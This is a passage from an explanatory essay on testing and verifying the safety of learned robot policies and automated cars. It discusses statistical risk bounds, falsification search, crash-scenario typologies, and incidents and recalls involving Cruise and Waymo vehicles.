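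Software testers have measured a similar effect with fuzzers, which test a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Some fuzzers adapt, changing their inputs in response to what they have found. Böhme warned in 2018 that the statistics strictly hold only for fuzzers that don't adapt, though in his tests on six programs they still worked reasonably well for one that does. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the usual estimators substantially underestimated the remaining risk for adaptive fuzzers, and that a tester might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

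For both an adaptive fuzzer and a robot in training, past runs come from a different distribution than future ones, although the fuzzer gets better at finding errors and the robot gets better at avoiding them. *NOVA* (2026), which studies how AI systems discover new knowledge, likewise restricts the Good-Turing estimate to samples from the system's current version.

An engineer can make the policy fixed again by ending training and testing the finished robot from scratch. But every later update resets the count of test runs to zero. For a one-in-a-million risk, even a small correction to the policy would require another three million runs.

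### How far a policy can change

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, found a way to carry part of a guarantee over to a changed policy. They start with a base policy and test it often enough to establish an upper limit on its risk, ε_base. The new policy must stay close to it. In every state, no action may become more than α times as likely as it was under the base policy. (The policies choose their actions at random, with some actions more likely than others.)

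If every step is at most α times as likely as before, a run of T steps is at most αᵀ times as likely. This also holds for each run that ends in failure, so the new risk is at most

ε_task = ε_base · αᵀ

The engineer doesn't need to know how the environment works or which states are dangerous, as long as the environment stays the same. If the new policy would exceed the limit in some state, a program replaces its probabilities with the closest permitted ones, so the guarantee also holds while the new policy is learning.

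In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without touching a hazard. About 10,000 test runs put the risk of failure under the base policy at no more than 0.9%. The researchers then made the robot faster. With α at 1.12, successful runs became 2.1% shorter, and the guaranteed limit on the risk rose to about 10%. With α at around 1.25, the limit reached 100%, so it no longer guaranteed anything.

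The robot's actual behaviour changed far less. Over the same range of α, the upper limit on the risk was about 2.5%, based on 1,000 test runs at each setting. That is higher than 0.9%, probably because there were only a tenth as many runs. When Cloete and colleagues trained the new policy within the limits from the start, the figure was still 2.5% with α at 100, and successful runs were 14.3% shorter. A policy trained without regard for the hazard was even faster at that setting but failed much more often.

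The formula soon becomes useless as runs get longer. To keep T small, the researchers had already cut the maximum length from 100 steps to 21 and made the robot choose actions a tenth as often. For the wheeled robot in the navigation studies, with up to 500 steps per attempt, an α of only 1.01 would multiply the limit by 145, raising a limit of 0.9% to more than 100%.

Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is very conservative. Without knowledge of the environment, the formula has to allow for the worst case, in which all the extra probability goes to actions that lead to failure. The method also doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for the base policy, so a one-in-a-million guarantee still begins with three million runs.

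### Searching for failures

If a failure is too rare to wait for, a program can look for it. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combine verification with a search in situations that the agent has rarely met. Their program works as follows:

1. It groups similar states from recorded runs and draws a graph of how the agent moves between the groups.
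2. Storm, a tool for checking models with probabilities, calculates whether the agent is likely enough to reach its goal without entering an unsafe group.
3. The search starts from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk and lets the agent act from there.
4. At each step, five neural networks encode the agent's situation. If their results are similar, the situation is probably familiar, and the program alters the state to make it less so. It moves towards states where the agent's predictions of its own reward are poor.
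5. If the estimated risk of the agent's next action exceeds a threshold, the program records a violation.

Le and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on a simulated patient who needs insulin. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. Limited to 100 runs, the search found 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, and its first run found a violation in every task.

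A rival method, DRLFuzz, found more violations in the insulin task (100), but they were much closer to the recorded data. In the navigation tasks, however, its violations were more varied. Neither method is clearly better at finding many different kinds of failure, which matters most for a list of safety properties.

The researchers also added a shield that hands control to a safer policy when the estimated risk is high. Storm then found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. An engineer who relied on Storm alone would have concluded that the shield had solved the problem. Storm can check only the graph, which leaves out situations that did not appear in the recorded runs.

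The program records a violation when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold, whether or not the agent then hits anything. The shield uses the same estimate, so an error in the estimate would affect both the shield and the recorded violations. The agent may also be unable to reach some of the altered states. Le and colleagues prove that their method misses a violation with at most a small, chosen probability, but only if the graph is good enough, the risk estimate is accurate everywhere and the networks reliably detect unfamiliar situations. These are strong assumptions, and the proof sketch doesn't account for a budget of only 100 runs.

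The search deliberately starts from dangerous states, so the 94 violations in 100 runs are also not a failure rate. An engineer could estimate the rate by giving less weight to violations in states that the search favoured more. If the search visits a doorway 1,000 times as often as the robot normally would, a collision there would count as a thousandth of a collision. But the engineer would need to know how often the robot would normally be in each state, and nobody knows this for a state that a program invented.

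A search of this kind needs a simulator, because the program has to put the agent directly into a chosen state, change that state slightly and continue from there. Nobody can place a real robot in the middle of a fast turn half a metre from a child, or set a patient's blood sugar to a dangerous level to see which dose the agent recommends. A simulator also makes ordinary testing faster. If each run takes a second of computing, 100 processors can complete three million in a little over eight hours. However, the results hold only for the simulated world.

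### Hazards that must not occur even once

Properties collected from real operation are unsuitable for rare and severe hazards. If a hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per run, a robot with 100,000 training runs has less than a 10% chance of encountering it. Most lists built from that training would therefore have no property for it. But 1,000 robots that each complete 100 runs a day would encounter it every ten days on average. If the first occurrence could kill someone, a property written afterwards would come too late to prevent that harm.

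For these hazards, someone has to write the property before the robot starts work, or compute a shield from a model that includes the hazard. Experts can't list every way a robot might crash, but they have a better chance of listing the catastrophic outcomes, which are far fewer. They can forbid a robot to go near a staircase without predicting how it might get there. Such a property can be very broad, since a few unnecessary detours matter little compared with a fall onto someone. Directed search in a simulator can then test whether the trained robot satisfies the property in unusual situations.

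Collected properties can still help if the program learns from milder events. An engineer could set the cost signal to 1 whenever the robot passes too close to a person at speed, so that the program writes a property without anyone getting hurt. This works for accidents that usually follow near misses, but not for a sudden brake failure on a ramp, which may give no warning before the first accident.

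## Expert scenario lists and crash records in automated driving

In automated driving, experts have written long lists of situations a car must be able to handle, and regulators collect many reports of failures on the road. Most entries describe a situation without naming a forbidden action, so they are not safety properties in the strict sense. But they can be used to check whether anyone had listed a real failure beforehand.

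### Thirty-seven kinds of crash

*Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007), written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, sorts crashes into 37 scenarios. It uses police-reported US crashes from 2004 that involved at least one car, van or light pickup. Each scenario describes how the vehicles were moving and what happened immediately before the crash. Examples are "running red light" and "lead vehicle stopped", in which a driver hits a stationary vehicle ahead.

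The first 36 scenarios cover about 99.4% of an estimated 5.94 million crashes, and the 37th, "other", covers the remaining 36,000 or so. The five most frequent scenarios account for 45% of the total, and "lead vehicle stopped" alone accounts for 975,000 crashes.

The list combines two older ones. General Motors started with 100 scenarios, each representing about 1% of the crash problem, and merged similar ones until 44 remained. The Department of Transportation's earlier list left out crashes with more than two vehicles and some rare types, such as vehicle failure. Najm and colleagues restored both.

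A coverage of 99.4% is easier to reach than it sounds. Najm and colleagues calculated it from the same 2004 data they had used to define the scenarios. Applying the finished list to crashes from later years would be a fairer test. The scenarios are also broad. "Pedestrian crash without prior vehicle maneuver" includes a child who runs out between parked cars, a man lying in the road at night and a driver walking away from a breakdown. Broad enough scenarios could cover every crash and still give engineers too little detail to build anything from.

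Broad categories suit the purpose of the typology, which is to show researchers which crashes matter most, but they are much less useful for deciding what a car should do. *Preliminary Estimates of Target Crash Populations for Concept Automated Vehicle Functions*, by Yanagisawa, Najm and Rau, estimated which crashes automated cars could address by combining the pre-crash scenario with location, driving conditions, speed and the driver's condition. If each of these four added factors had only five possible values, the 36 named scenarios would become 22,500 combinations. Many would contain few crashes or none, and the list would no longer look nearly complete.

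The typology also covers only police-reported crashes, nearly all of which involved human drivers in 2004. It has no category for a driverless taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### Driving competencies

Developers also use lists of competencies, things a car must be able to do. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, published a list of 47 in its 2017 safety report. The Department of Transportation had recommended 28 of them, which were adapted from work by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo added the other 19.

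The original 28 include responding to road works, obeying a police officer who is directing traffic, and moving out of the travel lane to park. Waymo's additions include responding to school buses and to animals. A single developer made the experts' list two thirds longer, and there is no reason to think that 47 was the final number. However, several of Waymo's recalls since 2025 concern situations already on the list of 47.

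### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi hit her too and then dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). It belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. An investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator describes the accident as the most severe in Cruise's history.

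Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. The serious errors came later. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* gives this sequence:

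1. The pedestrian fell out of view of the lidar, the car's laser sensor.
2. The left wheel ran over her, and the car stopped.
3. The software classified the impact as a side collision, although it was a frontal one.
4. Instead of making an emergency stop in place, the car tried to pull over to the kerb and moved about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with the pedestrian underneath.

The car had also misjudged its own position. It was already in the lane next to the kerb.

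Cruise's engineers had evidently foreseen frontal collisions, since the car had a suitable response to them. These findings don't establish whether anyone had considered a person trapped under a car that has already stopped. A rule for that danger could have simply kept the car still after any collision until a human had checked around and under it. The actual response seems to have depended on the direction of the impact, which the software got wrong.

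This accident would probably count as a pedestrian crash in the 2007 typology, so the list would cover it. But the typology's scenarios end at impact, and the dragging came afterwards.

It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. By the rule of three, five million miles without such an injury would have ruled out only rates above 0.6 per million miles, and only if the software had stayed the same throughout.

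### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. This rule caused no such trouble until August 2025, when Waymo released software with a different method of predicting what other road users intend to do. The new software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the way.

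Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. In November it updated the affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took precedence. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

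In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Missing rules and broken rules

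A failure can happen because no rule on the list forbids the action, or because the car breaks a rule on the list. Coverage measures the first problem, and the violation value measures the second. Adding another rule solves only the first problem, so it would not have prevented the school bus failures. It can also do harm, since a second rule made the cars drive on in those cases.

Several other failures have since led to recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flooded road, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the freeway construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the police officer case.

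| Failure | Relevant rule or response | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Stop in place after a frontal collision | The software classified the impact as a side collision |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Stay stopped for the bus | The rule against blocking priority vehicles took precedence |
| Waymo, school bus, January 2026 | Stay stopped for the bus | A remote worker wrongly reported that the signals were off |
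| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Slow down for deep water | The car slowed down but did not stop |
| Waymo, freeway construction, April and May 2026 | Keep out of construction zones | The cars gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both |
| Waymo, police officer, May 2026 | Obey the officer's signals | Something blocked the car's view of the officer |

Of the Waymo cases, the flooded road comes closest to a missing rule. The car detected the water on a road with a 40 mph limit, but its response was too weak. In the other cases, Waymo already had a rule that would have prevented the failure if the car had applied it correctly.

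The Cruise case is harder to classify. In plain English, there was a rule to "stop in place after a frontal collision", and the car broke it. But a safety property applies to the state the car observes, and the car had observed a side collision, so a program that checks properties would have found no violation. The officer at the junction poses a similar problem. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that the car had first obeyed the signal and stopped at the line. A property that depends only on the current camera image stops applying as soon as a lorry drives between the car and the officer, so it would also need to depend on what the car saw a few seconds earlier.

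In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough and how Waymo intended it to behave in school zones at drop-off time. Deciding who or what was at fault depends partly on whether the software had a rule to drive more slowly near a school at that hour and, if it did, whether the car followed it.

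The selection of these six failures favours known rules, so they don't show that missing rules are rare. A traffic violation is easy to notice because the law already describes it, and the police can issue a citation. When a car does something dangerous that no law or company rule mentions, the incident may not become an official case until someone gets hurt.

### Unknown scenarios in safety standards

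ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. The Cruise collision is an example, because nothing in the car was broken. The standard divides scenarios into four groups according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

Developers first deal with the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They then look for unknown ones, for example with long test drives and randomised simulations. Any they find join the known group and can then be dealt with. The standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. It doesn't require them to show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain, because that would be impossible.

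UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is safe enough. The standard includes long lists of prompts to stop developers from overlooking hazards others have already met. Because these lists have gaps, it also requires developers to monitor the product in use for signs that their assumptions were wrong.

The school bus failures expose a weakness in dividing scenarios this way. A stopped school bus was a known scenario, and Waymo says the cars began driving on like this only after the August release. An update to another part of the software had turned a scenario the cars could handle into a hazardous one. Developers therefore have to keep testing known scenarios, even those the cars have handled well.

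### From an incident to a test

Waymo first detected the school bus behaviour by monitoring its cars on the road. In October 2025, its engineers analysed why such events had become more frequent, found the conflict between the rules and wrote a correction. They validated the new software, then installed it in stages. A developer can also use the data recorded by the car to rebuild an incident in a simulator and run every later version of the software through it.

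A test that only replays the incident is like a narrow safety property made from one crash. To find out whether the correction works more generally, engineers have to vary the position of the bus, the timing of its lights and the traffic behind it. Even with these variations, a test based on the events of September 2025 would not have included a remote worker who gives the wrong answer.

Failures in the same broad category can keep changing, as they did in construction zones. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, corrected the software and resumed in late June.

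Another 11 events with closed lanes occurred from October to early November, according to TecnoAndroid. In one, a car tried to overtake police vehicles forming a moving roadblock and briefly ended up on the hard shoulder. California then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the US.

Each correction may well have prevented repeats of the earlier events. The counts don't show how well the corrections worked, because the number of freeway miles is unknown and Waymo's driverless fleet grew from 3,791 vehicles in the May recall report on flooded roads to 4,488 in November. But "closed lane" was too broad a category for engineers to treat as a single problem, as were pedestrian crashes in the typology.

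The temporary remedies are broad restrictions. After the car entered the flooded road, Waymo barred its vehicles from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The ban on freeways is broader still. Such restrictions cover every variant of the danger, including ones nobody has thought of, but they also forbid many safe journeys.

Testers can also look for dangerous combinations before they cause an incident. *Objective Test Scenarios for Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems* describes tests for cars that warn their drivers of an imminent crash. The tests draw partly on earlier research and crash statistics, and they include new scenarios in which two dangers arise almost at once. The school bus failures of 2025 came from a combination like this, a conflict between two rules that each made sense separately. Waymo's 47 competencies make 1,081 pairs, so testing every pair in many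 variations takes a lot of work, though a simulator can do much of it.

### What the records leave out

The number of recorded failures depends on who records them. Waymo reported 12 citations for driving past school buses, while schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. These figures cover different periods and use different definitions, so they don't contradict each other. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film passing vehicles, but without a camera or a witness, a violation of this kind can easily go unrecorded. NHTSA opened its first investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), because of media reports.

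Near misses are even harder to count. Waymo's recall report lists no collisions linked to the school bus behaviour, but in one of the Austin incidents a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. A record that counts only collisions would not distinguish this from an uneventful drive.

Records can also leave out the most important part of an accident. On the morning after the Cruise collision, the company briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles and other authorities. More than 100 employees already knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but those who gave the briefings did not point it out. They relied on a video, which poor internet connections disrupted in several meetings. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated and found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead the regulators, but the department says it learned of the dragging from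 another agency. Anyone writing safety rules from the first accounts would have known only that the car hit a pedestrian and stopped, so they would have had no reason to forbid it to move again.

Even a complete record covers only what happened under the rules in force at the time. If Cruise's cars had always stayed put after a collision, this car would probably not have dragged the pedestrian, because it detected the impact. But the same rule would have left cars standing in fast traffic after minor bumps, where other drivers might have run into them. Those crashes never happened, so no record can show how many there would have been. A developer could estimate the number by replaying recorded collisions in a simulator with the new rule, if the simulated drivers react to a stationary car as real ones would.
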